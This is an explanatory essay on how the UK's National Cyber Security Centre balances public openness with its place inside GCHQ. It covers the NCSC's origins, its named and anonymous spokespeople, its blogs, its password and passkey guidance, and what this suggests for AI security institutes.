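# Public openness at the UK National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ, and what it implies for AI security institutes

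## What is the NCSC, and why was it put inside GCHQ?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government's public authority on cyber security. It advises companies, public bodies and private citizens on protecting their devices and online accounts, and helps victims of serious attacks limit the damage and recover. It started work in October 2016 and is headquartered in Victoria, central London. It is part of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the intelligence agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes for the British state. The NCSC is open about this and includes the words "a part of GCHQ" in the first sentence of its description of itself.

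The NCSC's public advice works only if people believe it, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which spent most of its history avoiding public attention. How this arrangement came about is also relevant to the government institutes that now test advanced AI systems. The British one, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, defines its purpose mainly as protection against security threats. Its staff also need the trust of outside researchers and companies while holding information they cannot publish.

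### What GCHQ does

GCHQ began at the end of the First World War as the Government Code and Cypher School. Its codebreakers broke the German Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the agency later moved to Cheltenham. The journalists Duncan Campbell and Mark Hosenball exposed it in the magazine *Time Out* in 1976, as SecurityWeek's *UK's Top Spy Agency Coming Out of the Shadows* recounts, and the government deported Hosenball, an American, as a threat to national security. GCHQ kept even its scientific successes secret. Its employee James Ellis conceived public key encryption, which now protects much internet traffic, before the American researchers who became famous for it, but GCHQ didn't disclose the work until 1997.

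The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ two functions. The first is signals intelligence. GCHQ may monitor or interfere with electromagnetic and other emissions, and with the equipment that produces them, and may extract information from encrypted material. This means its staff collect calls, messages and data, and break into equipment to get them. The second function is to advise on languages, cryptography and the protection of information. The two can conflict, because a flaw in a popular product can help GCHQ collect intelligence while endangering the people its advisers serve.

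The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* originally allowed GCHQ to give that advice only to the armed forces, government departments and any other organisation approved in a manner that the Prime Minister could specify. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, passed in the year the NCSC opened, replaced the last item with "other organisations or persons, or to the general public", so GCHQ could then advise anyone, in Britain or abroad.

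GCHQ protects its secrets by classifying information according to the harm its release could do. British officials use three levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. People need a security clearance to read material at the higher levels, and they can work on top-secret material only in specially equipped buildings and on specially equipped computer networks. Classification complicates the work of anyone whose job is to warn others. If analysts learn of a planned attack from an intercepted message, a public warning has to leave out how they know, and in some cases the warning alone would reveal to the attacker that someone was listening.

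### CESG, the adviser behind closed doors

Before 2016, an arm of GCHQ called the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG) was responsible for the advisory function. *Organising a Government for Cyber* (Hannigan, 2019), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, is the fullest account of CESG and what replaced it. It is a memoir by Robert Hannigan, who was director of GCHQ when the government created the NCSC and helped to make that decision. The admiring foreword is by William Hague, who as foreign secretary had chaired the Cabinet's committee on cyber security. The paper is therefore good evidence of what the founders were thinking, but weaker evidence of how well their plan worked.

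Hannigan describes CESG as a kind of consultant. It set cryptographic standards, advised departments on protecting state information and was responsible for the security of non-military government networks, but it had few powers to enforce its advice. Its reputation was mixed among these customers and lower inside GCHQ, where many colleagues saw information security as dry work compared with intelligence gathering and a posting to CESG as a step backwards or downwards. Hannigan credits his two predecessors, David Pepper and Iain Lobban, with doing much to correct this, and in 2012 Lobban launched a short guide to cyber security for company boards. But Hannigan judges that CESG was not yet ready to lead in public.

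The NCSC took on a much larger job. Its staff would lead the response to any attack of national significance, assess the threat to the country, run the exchange of threat information with companies, and give the definitive official advice to everyone from power station operators to ordinary consumers. They would also run automated defences for the whole country under a programme called Active Cyber Defence. Hannigan and his colleagues underestimated the workload. The first director of incident response handled around 600 major incidents in a year. The NCSC would not take calls about every fraud. It also would not become a regulator, because companies tell regulators as little as they can and the NCSC needed companies to talk to it.

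### The decision of 2015

The case for some kind of national centre was easy to make. About 15 departments, agencies and police bodies thought they had a key role in cyber security, few of their people had deep technical skills, and nobody could say in advance who would handle a given incident. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, came to GCHQ's London office to complain that companies were getting advice from too many parts of government. He also complained to George Osborne, the chancellor of the exchequer (Britain's finance minister), who by the time of the decision chaired the ministerial committee on cyber.

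It was harder to decide who should own the centre. Many departments preferred to put the existing bodies in one building under a coordinator, as Australia was doing at the time, because each department would then keep control of its own people. Hannigan writes that this fell well short of what ministers wanted. In his *Chancellor's speech to GCHQ on cyber security* (November 2015), Osborne instead announced a new body that would report to GCHQ, along with £1.9 billion of spending. According to UKAuthority's *National cyber plan targets government systems*, the new body would replace the existing organisations with "a single point of contact".

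The first reason Hannigan gives for choosing GCHQ is skills. Only two parts of government recruited and kept cyber security experts: CESG and a small group in the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a branch of the domestic security service MI5. David Cameron, the prime minister, had noticed that whenever an incident brought many departments together, most of the questions went to GCHQ. Ministers thought GCHQ was the obvious place for the new centre.

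The need for skilled staff did not by itself require putting the NCSC inside GCHQ, because the government could have moved CESG out and made it the core of a new civilian agency. Moving GCHQ's data would have been harder. For some years officials had assumed that non-secret teams could deal with most incidents and would call in GCHQ for the most sophisticated attacks by foreign states. In practice, Hannigan writes, GCHQ was detecting and defending against a rising number of high-grade attacks, using secret data and analytical tools that no civilian body had. The NCSC's leaders still rely on this point. Its present chief executive, Horne (2024), said in *NCSC Annual Review launch 2024* that hostile activity was growing more frequent and more sophisticated, and that the NCSC could see this in intelligence available to it "through being part of GCHQ". Outsiders cannot check how much that intelligence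 adds, which weakens the argument as a public justification, even if it is correct.

Another reason was that allied intelligence services already exchanged material with GCHQ and trusted how it handled what they sent. Hannigan thinks they would have struggled to deal with a new civil service body, however competent, and that GCHQ's complete ownership of the NCSC reassured them. This may be the hardest of his reasons to get around, because a new agency can hire experts and get clearance to read secret reports, but it doesn't start with the trust that foreign intelligence services have built up in an older one.

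The merger combined CESG, MI5's cyber staff, the national computer emergency response team (CERT-UK) and a cross-government unit that assessed cyber threats. All their staff became full members of GCHQ. Police and prosecutors stayed outside because British law enforcement has to be independent of the intelligence agencies. The National Crime Agency still works closely with the centre. Ciaran Martin, a career civil servant who had been running GCHQ's cyber security work, became the first chief executive.

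### What people worried about

Departments disliked handing control to an intelligence agency with what Hannigan calls an "unusual culture". Andrew Parker, the head of MI5, brought them round by giving up his own cyber team to the new centre. Once one intelligence service had given staff to another, civilian departments found it harder to refuse.

Politicians worried that companies might not take security advice from GCHQ after Edward Snowden's leaks. In 2013 Snowden, who had worked in American intelligence, leaked documents on mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. They described Tempora, a project in which GCHQ allegedly collected vast quantities of personal internet communications and shared them with the US National Security Agency. GCHQ was also accused of infecting the computers of staff at Belgacom, a Belgian telecommunications company, to get at its customers. Hannigan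 responds that industry was "universally in favour" of a centre with deep expertise and that the public had always supported GCHQ. He cites no survey for either claim, and the first is too sweeping to take at face value, because companies can want an agency's expert help and still be careful about what they tell it.

Hannigan thinks the greater difficulty lay inside GCHQ. CESG's core staff already knew that nobody could do cyber security entirely at top-secret level inside a closed site, but most of their colleagues belonged to an organisation even less public than MI5 or the foreign intelligence service, MI6. Making a large part of it public-facing had, in his words, "severe practical implications for future careers". He does not list them, but one is presumably that an officer whose name and face are public is harder to post to covert work later. Hannigan adds that both sides had strong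 incentives to move apart, and that CESG was unsure it wanted the national role.

His successor, Jeremy Fleming, who became director in 2017, made a similar admission in the *Telegraph* that October, around the NCSC's first anniversary. He wrote that the centre worked closely with companies, often with little or no classification, sought out the media and had a high profile in schools and universities. In the passage that SecurityWeek quotes, he said this "can feel deeply challenging" for an agency that had by necessity worked in the shadows. Fleming was defending the arrangement, and he argued that keeping citizens safe online "must become and remain" as much a part of GCHQ's mission as foreign intelligence and counter-terrorism. His use of "become" implies that, a year after the merger, he did not yet treat the two halves of the agency as equals.

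### Why technical respect required openness

Despite this discomfort, Hannigan argues that the NCSC had to be more than a bigger CESG with a public telephone number. Software engineers and security researchers routinely publish their reasoning and code, often on sites such as GitHub where anyone can inspect and correct it. He thinks that to earn their respect for world-class expertise, the NCSC needed a degree of openness and accountability that intelligence agencies can seldom allow themselves. In practice, the NCSC explained the thinking behind its advice and invited replies, partly through blogs whose authors mostly stayed anonymous.

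He also says that most of the computers that need protecting lie outside government networks, and that the NCSC has no regulatory power over their owners and prefers to set out principles and outcomes instead of detailed rules. So it has to persuade those owners, and an engineer who receives a principle without an explanation has little to go on when applying it to a particular network. CESG could get by with a mixed reputation because its customers were other officials, but the NCSC needs a better one because its customers can ignore it.

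The argument supports openness about technical reasoning with people able to judge it, but gives GCHQ no reason to reveal anything about its interception work or the evidence behind a particular warning. Even this openness was incomplete by 2019. Hannigan, by then working in the private sector, wrote that the NCSC still had to convince companies that information would flow in both directions and that government would release it quickly enough to be useful. He also acknowledged that openness required a large communications department, and a good deal of technical self-confidence from staff who had always worked in secret and now had to defend their views in front of strangers.

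### Two sites and two ministers

The choice of building reflects the compromise. On the day of Osborne's speech, Foster (2015) reported in *More security spending unveiled by George Osborne in wake of Paris attacks* that the centre would open in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based, but it went to Victoria instead. Osborne wanted it to feel unlike a government department and to welcome companies. Despite some opposition, its founders got permission to take space in a new commercial development, close enough to Whitehall for emergency meetings. Staff can handle top-secret material in the office, but most of the work there is unclassified, so people without clearance can come in. They include company employees on loan to the NCSC under a scheme called Industry 100, who sit alongside its officials.

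Visitors to Victoria do not see the rest of the centre. Hannigan put the NCSC's total staff at around 740 in early 2019, and he expected that several hundred of them would probably always have to work in GCHQ's high-classification buildings in Cheltenham and elsewhere. If "several hundred" means three or four hundred, that is about half of the organisation.

Authority over the NCSC also runs along two lines. According to Hannigan's 2019 account, the chief executive sits on GCHQ's board and reports to its director, who reports to the foreign secretary. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* provides the legal basis for the top of this line by putting GCHQ's operations under a director whom a secretary of state appoints. But a different minister, David Lidington, answered to Parliament for the NCSC and the national cyber strategy as chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office post.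 He could explain the centre's performance to members of Parliament but was not in its chain of command. For the secret part of the work, Parliament had to rely on the separate arrangements for overseeing the intelligence agencies. Hannigan called this a work in progress and thought the government would almost certainly have to revisit it.

The basic arrangement has lasted. Rowe reported in *GCHQ on cyber, AI* that Anne Keast-Butler, GCHQ's director, described the NCSC as "a part of GCHQ" at Bletchley Park in May 2026. The occasion, GCHQ's first public Annual Lecture, was itself a small sign of change at the agency. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2026*, which covers its tenth year, opens with forewords by Richard Horne, the chief executive, and a minister of state, and a message from GCHQ's director. The *Annual Review 2024* also had contributions from a minister, the director and the chief executive.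 Minister of state is a more junior rank than the one Lidington held in 2019. A foreword does not establish who leads on cyber in government, but Hannigan had warned that junior ministers responsible for cyber tend to lack leverage even over their own departments.

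## Who speaks for the NCSC, and what do its blogs disclose?

All four people who have led the NCSC did so under their full names. Ciaran Martin was chief executive until 2020 and Lindy Cameron until early 2024. Felicity Oswald then filled in for some months before Richard Horne took over. Senior technologists also use their full names, including Ian Levy, who was technical director from the start until 2022, and Ollie Whitehouse, who is now chief technology officer. Most of the specialists who write the NCSC's blogs and guidance are harder to identify, because they sign with a first name and an initial or do not sign at all.

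### Who gets a surname

Some NCSC staff below the most senior level also use their full names in public. Alex Dewdney, the director of engagement, and Chris Ensor, a deputy director, gave a joint interview at a conference in Liverpool in March 2017, which Dallaway (2017) called a "rare opportunity". Dewdney said the NCSC should certainly give security products and services a stamp of approval but needed to change how it did so. Ensor used his full name again in a University of Oxford (2022) podcast. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, put his full name to a blog.

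Other experienced staff appear in public without a surname. One of them, Emma W, has worked for GCHQ and the NCSC for 22 years, according to her Impact Conference biography. She runs Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and has published guidance on passwords and security culture. According to the biography, she will "rant reliably, at any time" about badly designed phishing tests and blaming people for being bad at security.

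Part of the explanation is the concern, raised in Hannigan's 2019 paper, about how a public role would affect the later careers of GCHQ staff. A surname would also help a foreign intelligence service find an officer's home, relatives and past. A first name and an initial reveal much less, and still let readers link an author's pieces. But outsiders cannot look up the author's qualifications or previous employers, so they have to judge the argument on its own or trust the NCSC's choice of author.

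This works less well for a chief executive, who has to answer questions in public. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's transcript *Cyber Security* (2018) records Martin giving evidence that June beside his minister, David Lidington. Parliament could hardly hold an official to an answer without knowing who gave it. In some cases the official's identity was also already public. Horne and Whitehouse had both testified in public to the same committee before they joined the NCSC, Horne as a partner at the accountancy firm PwC and Whitehouse as technical director of the security company NCC Group.

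Levy, by contrast, came from inside GCHQ. He joined in 2000 and had become its technical director of cyber security before he moved to the NCSC, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC's Levy steps down after 20-year intelligence career*. A career in secret intelligence therefore does not rule out a public role. GCHQ seems to decide who can have a public role based on their post, and to assume that people in most expert posts may still need privacy.

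### The National Cyber Force's commander

Avowal is the official public acknowledgement of a secret body, a person's role in it, or one of its activities. It can come years after the fact. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence set up the National Cyber Force in 2020 to carry out cyber operations against hostile states, terrorists and serious criminals. The government avowed the force's commander, James Babbage, only in April 2023, in the press release *National Cyber Force reveals how daily cyber operations protect the UK* (2023). Babbage had been a GCHQ intelligence officer for nearly 30 years and had led the force since it began.

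The stated reason was a commitment to transparency about how Britain conducts responsible cyber operations. On the same day, the government published a document on the force's principles and listed the kinds of work the force had done, such as protecting military deployments and removing child sexual abuse material from public websites, but described no individual operation. According to the release, the force sometimes wants its targets not to realise that a cyber operation is causing their problems, because the uncertainty adds to the effect.

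The two organisations name their leaders for different purposes. The NCSC needs companies to call it, and a well-known chief executive helps with that. Because the force has named Babbage, the public knows who is responsible for its covert work, but outsiders can't use his name to judge whether a particular operation was lawful or wise. The force could name its commander without becoming more open about its daily work.

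### Levy's blog of November 2016

Levy (2016) set out the NCSC's plan for automated national defences in *Active Cyber Defence*, when the centre was a month old. He posted it on 1 November, the day the chancellor announced a new national cyber security strategy. He described it as a high-level overview, but it covers nine lines of work and often names the technical standard or company involved.

Criminals can send email that appears to come from the tax office because email was not designed to check who the sender is. A standard called DMARC lets the owner of a web domain tell other people's mail servers what to do with messages that falsely use its name. Levy wanted every government domain to adopt DMARC first, to show that even a very large organisation could manage it. The NCSC could then press banks and other trusted brands to follow. He proposed making the government the "guinea pig"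 in response to a complaint he reports from industry that governments demand better security without understanding the cost.

Levy admits that the programme wouldn't affect the most carefully targeted attacks, at least at first, that some of the measures would fail, and that attacks would still get through and do harm. He says the standard advice not to open an attachment or click a link "unless you trust it" is "dumb", because most people can't tell whether an email is genuine. He concedes that officials had long berated other parts of government when they could have helped them. He writes "We don't know yet" about an experiment that would send data from government workstations to a central system in the hope of detecting unknown attacks. He is also unsure what the work on critical infrastructure will look like.

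Levy answers his critics most directly on filtering. The domain name system (DNS) turns a website's name into the number a computer needs to reach it. A filtered service does not return the number for a site known to be harmful. Martin had raised the idea in a speech that September, and some people suspected that GCHQ wanted it for other purposes. Levy replied that "No-one – not even me – is daft enough" to suggest that GCHQ should run this system for the whole country. The NCSC would build a filter for the public sector and then encourage internet providers to offer their own. Providers could use the NCSC's list of harmful sites or other data, and customers could opt out. He argued that the opt-out would make the filter a poor tool for censorship, because the people a censor wanted to target would use it.

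The point about opting out is strong, and customers could check whether their provider offered it. They would find it harder to check Levy's assurance that the list would contain only security threats. He says some of the entries will come from "NCSC's sovereign capabilities", a phrase he does not explain but which presumably covers GCHQ's own data. He also raises two technical objections without really answering them. Criminals could point their malicious software at a different DNS server, and they could get around checks for outdated software by using new software. He says the NCSC has thought about both, and on the second he adds only that some simple measures would be a sensible response.

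The tone is far from that of a government notice. Levy writes as "I" and makes up a fake address ending in "honestly-we-wouldnt-lie.xyz" to illustrate deceptive domains. Near the end he says it is time to stop talking about "what the winged ninja cyber monkeys can do". He gives no details of the secret work. In one heading he promises action against adversaries "in ways that only GCHQ can do", but the only text beneath it is a remark that this is "euphemistic by design", followed by a smiley. Readers learn that something exists and that Levy won't discuss it, which is at least more candid than leaving it out.

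At the end of the post, Levy committed to making the NCSC trustworthy and transparent. He intended it to publish "as much as possible" about its work and the results, because cyber security lacked unbiased evidence and needed peer review.

### The case against relying on secrecy

Levy argued for this openness most fully in a February 2017 interview with Josh Loeb for *E&T*, the Institution of Engineering and Technology's magazine, on the day the Queen opened the London office. Loeb asked whether publishing defensive methods went against the habits of the secret services. Levy answered that a defence fails if it depends entirely on the attacker not knowing what he faces. He called this an axiom of security and dismissed "pretending nobody knows what you're doing".

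The idea is old in cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. Attackers test systems, steal documents and recruit insiders, so a defender has to assume they will eventually learn the design. Openness also lets other experts find mistakes and other organisations copy what works. Levy told Loeb that the architecture mattered less than how the NCSC used it and joined the parts together across the country.

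Levy's argument is about defences that rely on secrecy alone, so it does not imply that a defender should publish everything. A bank can describe its vault door and still keep the combination secret. The argument also does not carry over to GCHQ's intelligence work, which often depends on targets not knowing about it. A target who learns that someone is intercepting his phone can stop using it. Levy's principle therefore supports openness about how the NCSC defends networks, but does not settle how much GCHQ should say about anything else.

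### "Medieval witchcraft"

Levy was much ruder about security companies than about hackers. At a Microsoft conference in 2016 he accused the industry of making every threat sound so bad that customers felt unable to defend themselves. ITPro's *Top GCHQ director calls security industry "witchcraft"* (2016) quotes him as saying, "Nowhere else in public policy do you allow fear to rule". Vendors often call skilled attackers "advanced persistent threats", but Levy preferred "adequate pernicious toerags" because many of them rely on old flaws that already have a fix. His team also calculated that following the usual password advice was like memorising a new 660-digit number every month.

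He repeated the charge a few months later at Enigma, a US security conference, where USENIX's *Dr Ian Levy* billed him as the British government's "chief cyber security geek". According to BBC News' *Security firms 'overstate hackers' abilities to boost sales'* (2017), he compared security firms' products to magic amulets and called the business "medieval witchcraft". As an example, he cited an attack on a British telecoms company that used a technique older than the teenager suspected of carrying it out. He recommended the NCSC's own advice to businesses as "not completely crap".

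Companies that believe attackers are unstoppable have little reason to install updates, and they may spend the money on equipment they don't need. The NCSC had nothing to sell, which gave Levy some standing to make this point. ITPro noted that his plea for less fear sat awkwardly with the claim by Philip Hammond, the chancellor, that Britain needed offensive cyber weapons to retaliate against foreign states.

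Martin made the same case more diplomatically. In a June 2017 speech, WiredGov's *Defending the borders of your business in a digital era*, he made fun of the imaginary, unbeatable hacker who is Russian, Chinese and North Korean at once, but said that professional attackers, some backed by states, did pose a national security risk of the first order. The following year he told an audience in Dublin that "Fear and mystique has been the enemy of sound public policy". In The Irish Times' *Less fear and more transparency key to fighting cybercrime*, he also called the NCSC "the most transparent public cybersecurity agency in the world".

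The newspaper gives no ranking to support that claim. Martin expected the NCSC to declassify a lot of information so that people under attack could act on it, and he accepted "a managed risk" in doing so. For an agency inside GCHQ, declassifying information is a bigger concession than writing an informal blog, because a declassified warning can show an adversary what the defenders have noticed.

### Which promises did the NCSC keep?

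Levy and his colleagues made some commitments more firmly than others. They firmly promised to publish performance data, and the NCSC kept that promise in February 2018 by releasing first-year results for Active Cyber Defence.

Levy was more careful about software. He told Loeb that the intention was to open source "a lot of the tools", meaning to release the code for anyone to use and change. He also said the NCSC would try to publish the algorithm that combined many kinds of data into a threat feed, a regularly updated list of the sites and servers that attackers use. IFSEC Global's coverage of the launch said only that the NCSC would publish some of its code. The NCSC later released Logging Made Easy, a free, open-source kit that helps small organisations record activity on their computers, and the American cyber security agency took over the project in 2023. The kit is very different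 from the national filtering systems Levy had been describing. It is unclear whether the NCSC ever published the threat feed algorithm.

Levy never promised to put the threat feed on the internet, saying only "Maybe, I don't know" when the subject came up. The NCSC does not appear to have done so. Even given his principle about secrecy, there is good reason for caution, because an attacker who could read the full list would see which of his sites the defenders had found and could move to new ones. The 2016 blog had offered the list to internet providers, who can block the sites on it. This gives the public most of the benefit without showing attackers the list.

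### Blogs, speeches and podcasts in 2025 and 2026

The NCSC now speaks through many more outlets than one outspoken technical director, including blogs, speeches and a podcast called the Cyber Series on its website. An April 2026 archive of its *Blog posts* page describes the blogs as insight into the "thoughts, good practice and stories" of the NCSC and its partners.

Whitehouse, who does Levy's old job under a new title, is connected with *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), a weekly newsletter on the commercial platform Substack. It gathers links to security news and research, much of it by people outside government. The issue for the first week of July 2026 linked to an NCSC article in which penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, said organisations could make their job harder by dividing networks into segments and keeping good logs. An issue in February listed the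 recording of a panel on which Whitehouse had sat with Martin, by then a professor at Oxford. Issues often report that little of note happened operationally that week, but readers can't know whether this is also true of classified work.

Horne uses speeches more than blogs, and he tells stories in them. *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026) begins with a woman running for a Tube train. Her life takes one course if she catches it, gets home early and finds her partner with someone else, and another if she misses it. He put the day's main message more bluntly: "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The headline of the official announcement, *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026), was that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

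This is much more frightening than anything Levy or Martin wanted to tell the public in 2017, though the diagnosis is similar. Levy complained that attackers succeeded with old techniques against neglected systems, and the 2026 announcement warns that AI will find and exploit longstanding weaknesses in the same sort of system. The difference is that attackers can now do it faster. The NCSC still has no product to sell, but anyone who accepted Levy's point about incentives might ask the agency to show its evidence when it forecasts attacks by a particular date.

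Chismon's blog of September 2026 is closer to the older style. Alexander Martin (2026) reported its reasoning for the news site The Record in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI system gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the break-in works or the planted software makes contact, but a defender's system gets no such signal. The defender's system also acts on live equipment, where a bad update or firewall rule can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", and called this "an inconvenient truth".

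It was particularly inconvenient for the NCSC because the agency was building Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make such autonomous actions safe enough to use. He suggested starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and offered a framework for judging the rest by how far an action reaches, how much it affects, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can undo it. Engineers can test those criteria against a real network and object if they fail. Alexander Martin also reported that the NCSC would soon publish a research agenda on using AI for cyber defence.

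### The research problem book

A problem book lists questions that an organisation can't yet answer and would like researchers to work on. NCSC's *The Sociotechnical Security Group Problem Book*, an edition from around 2020, contains nine problems from a team that studies how people and technology interact. One is how to design systems that are both secure and usable, on the grounds that an unusable system can't be secure. Another is what security data can really show, and the book says that some of the commercial tools for analysing it are good and some poor. The team writes that it does not aim to prescribe solutions. It invites "discussion, contributions and ideas", and the address for replies belongs to a "helen.l".

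VeTSS (2024), a British research institute that works on proving software correct, described the NCSC Problem Book as a high-level tool for discussion within the organisation, whereas it said that books from two other research institutes help to direct research in their fields. The remark is brief, comes from a document about something else, and may refer to a different edition, but it suggests that a written invitation had not persuaded every academic that the NCSC wanted their input.

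In October 2026 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to the book. In the blog introducing it, signed by Paul J and Brad A, the NCSC (2026) says that the latest systems are changing what is possible for both attackers and defenders. The book shows academics some of what the agency does not know, which helps anyone choosing a project or applying for funding. The NCSC still chooses the questions, and is unlikely to include problems that it can describe only with secret information.

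### Do the blogs still invite disagreement?

Levy's 2016 post talks about peer review but ends without asking for comments or saying where to send them. It did give critics a signed argument that they could take up with Levy in person, and some did. When he left, Jaya Baloo, the head of security at the antivirus company Avast, told The Stack that they had often disagreed but that he "genuinely listened". People are generous in farewell tributes, so this is weak evidence about the agency as a whole, but it does describe a real exchange. Computer Weekly reported that Levy, in his own farewell, hoped outsiders would go on challenging his successor.

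Many of the 2026 blogs read as instructions. In May, the summary of NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) told organisations that they "must act now". NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, states its demand in the title. An agency that sees a danger coming has good reason to write this way, and a busy manager may prefer instructions to a debate.

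Other posts ask readers for help. The NCSC's *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security* concedes that better culture will take "far more than NCSC guidance" and calls on security professionals, culture specialists and company leaders to help put its principles into practice. It does not ask them whether the principles are right. The NCSC went further in its article on penetration testers, for which it sought outsiders' views and then published them.

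Chismon's post is the best recent example of a blog that gives readers something to dispute, and that is probably connected to his signing it with his full name. Readers who think he is wrong know whom to write to and can question him at a conference. Replying to Paul J, who gives only an initial for his surname, is more awkward. *Securing the age of AI*, published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, is even less personal, as BCS billed it as an interview with GCHQ. In it, GCHQ describes the NCSC's guidance as "tailored, credible, and practical", whereas Levy would probably have let readers judge that for themselves.

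## How is its advice written for non-specialists, and does it reach them?

The NCSC's blogs mostly suit readers who already know something about computer security. For everyone else it publishes guidance. One of the best-known pieces, *10 Steps to Cyber Security*, is the guide for company boards that Iain Lobban launched in 2012, before the NCSC existed. GCHQ produced it with the business department, the Cabinet Office and MI5's infrastructure branch. According to Hannigan, many companies at the time left cyber security to the IT department, and the guide's main idea was that directors needed help to see cyber attacks as a risk they could manage like any other.

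### From ten steps to six kinds of reader

The first of the ten steps was for the board to decide how much risk the company would accept and how to manage it. The other nine were secure set-up of equipment, network defences, limits on what each user can do, staff training, plans for handling incidents, protection against malicious software, monitoring, home working, and rules for removable media such as USB sticks. Some of the wording was hard to understand for anyone outside an IT department. One instruction on a later NCSC poster that Hannigan reproduces is to "define a baseline build for all devices", which means choosing a standard secure set-up for every computer and phone.

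Since then, the list has gained steps on keeping track of important equipment and data and on the security of suppliers, while removable media and home working no longer have separate steps. The current version appears in the latest annual survey from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The ten steps are still for medium and large organisations, so small businesses need different guidance.

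The NCSC website now sorts its advice by reader, with sections for families, sole traders, small and medium-sized organisations, large organisations, the public sector and cyber security professionals. It also has a glossary and a page on how to check whether someone claiming to be from the NCSC really is.

The NCSC can publish the same advice in more than one version. On 6 August 2021 the NCSC (2021) published a news item about passwords and labelled it for all six groups. The same day it published a longer blog post explaining the reasoning, which it labelled only for large organisations, the public sector and professionals. Anyone can read either, but the NCSC evidently expected most families to want the instruction and the people who set password rules for others to want the reasoning.

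### Why the password rules changed

For years, most organisations required complex passwords, with capitals, digits and symbols, and made users change them regularly, often every 90 days. British security agencies had also recommended complex passwords, but GCHQ reversed this advice in 2015 (ITPro, *Should you heed GCHQ's password advice?*). Its new guidance estimated that the average British person had 22 passwords, more than most people can remember. Ciaran Martin, then at GCHQ, said that complex passwords "do not usually frustrate attackers" but make users' lives much harder.

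Emma W argues against forced password changes in *The problems with forcing regular password expiry*, which the NCSC published in the month it started work. Changing a password should lock out an attacker who has learned it, but only if the attacker can't guess the new one. People who already have dozens of passwords tend to choose a new one that resembles the old one or that they use elsewhere. They are also more likely to write it down, or to forget it and need the help desk to reset it. She concludes that the more often an organisation forces changes, the more vulnerable it becomes overall.

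She suggests showing users when someone last tried to log in to their account, so that they can report attempts they did not make. Her post has no figures on how often attackers guess the replacement password, so a sceptical manager has only the reasoning to judge. Her reasoning is persuasive about routine changes by people who choose their own passwords, but it gives no reason to keep a password known to be stolen.

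The other half of the old rule, which required a digit and a symbol to make passwords more varied, lasted longer in practice. In her August 2021 blog post *The logic behind three random words*, Kate R explains that people meet this requirement in predictable ways, such as replacing the letter "o" with a zero or adding an exclamation mark at the end. Attackers know these habits and program their guessing software to try them. Her example is "Pa55word!", which can satisfy a website's complexity rules but is still easy to guess.

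The NCSC's alternative is to join three random words together. Kate R gives four reasons for it:

- Several words are usually longer than one.
- The name contains the whole instruction, so the NCSC can explain it quickly in any medium.
- It gets people away from the habit of altering a single word or name.
- People can remember the result and type it correctly.

Three words picked at random from a list of 10,000 give a trillion possible passwords. Eight characters picked at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard give about 6,600 trillion, so in theory the complex password is thousands of times stronger. But people rarely pick characters at random, and software that tries common words with common substitutions will find many of their passwords early on. People don't pick words entirely at random either, and a thief who steals a badly protected password file and can test billions of guesses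 a second could try a trillion possibilities in minutes. Kate R claims only that three random words are strong enough for many purposes, and says that the random passwords made by a password manager, a program that creates and stores them, are stronger.

She also answers objections from the NCSC's own customers. One is that attackers have software designed to guess three-word passwords. She agrees, but says they also have software for complex ones, and which works faster depends on assumptions about people's behaviour. An attacker who faces a mixture of both has to run several programs, which takes longer. Another objection is that nobody can remember three words for every account. She replies that people should store their passwords, and that writing them on paper is acceptable. She acknowledges that the method could become less effective if too many people adopted it, and hopes that the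 industry will have moved away from passwords before then.

In ITPro's *Skip three words use password managers*, a columnist who generally admires the NCSC wrote that its three-word password advice "was wrong then and remains so to this day". The columnist is right that a password manager gives better protection to someone who uses one. But the NCSC had been recommending them for some time, few people had taken them up, and it wanted advice for the rest.

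Other organisations can also garble the advice when they pass it on. Gloucestershire County Council's *Passwords* tells residents that national guidance is to use three random words, then says that passwords should contain capitals, digits and punctuation. It recommends turning "SouthLakeHeat" into "$0uthLak3H3@t". This brings back the substitutions the NCSC wanted people to stop relying on, and makes the password much harder to remember. The council had evidently picked up the instruction without the reasoning, though one page can't show how common the problem is.

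### From passwords to passkeys

In April 2026 the NCSC went further and told consumers to use passkeys instead of passwords wherever they could. A passkey is a pair of matching digital keys that the user's phone or computer creates for one website. The device keeps one key secret and gives the other to the site. When the user logs in, the site sends a new challenge, the device answers it with the secret key, and the site checks the answer with the key it was given. The user only has to approve the login, for example with a fingerprint, and has no password to remember or type into a fake website.

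The announcement, NCSC's *Leave passwords in the past*, said passkeys should be consumers' first choice for all digital services. A year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Backs Passkeys, Hailing a New Era of Sign-in*, the agency was still worried about inconsistencies, including the several kinds of passkey on offer. It then worked with the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the technology, and saw passkeys succeed in the National Health Service.

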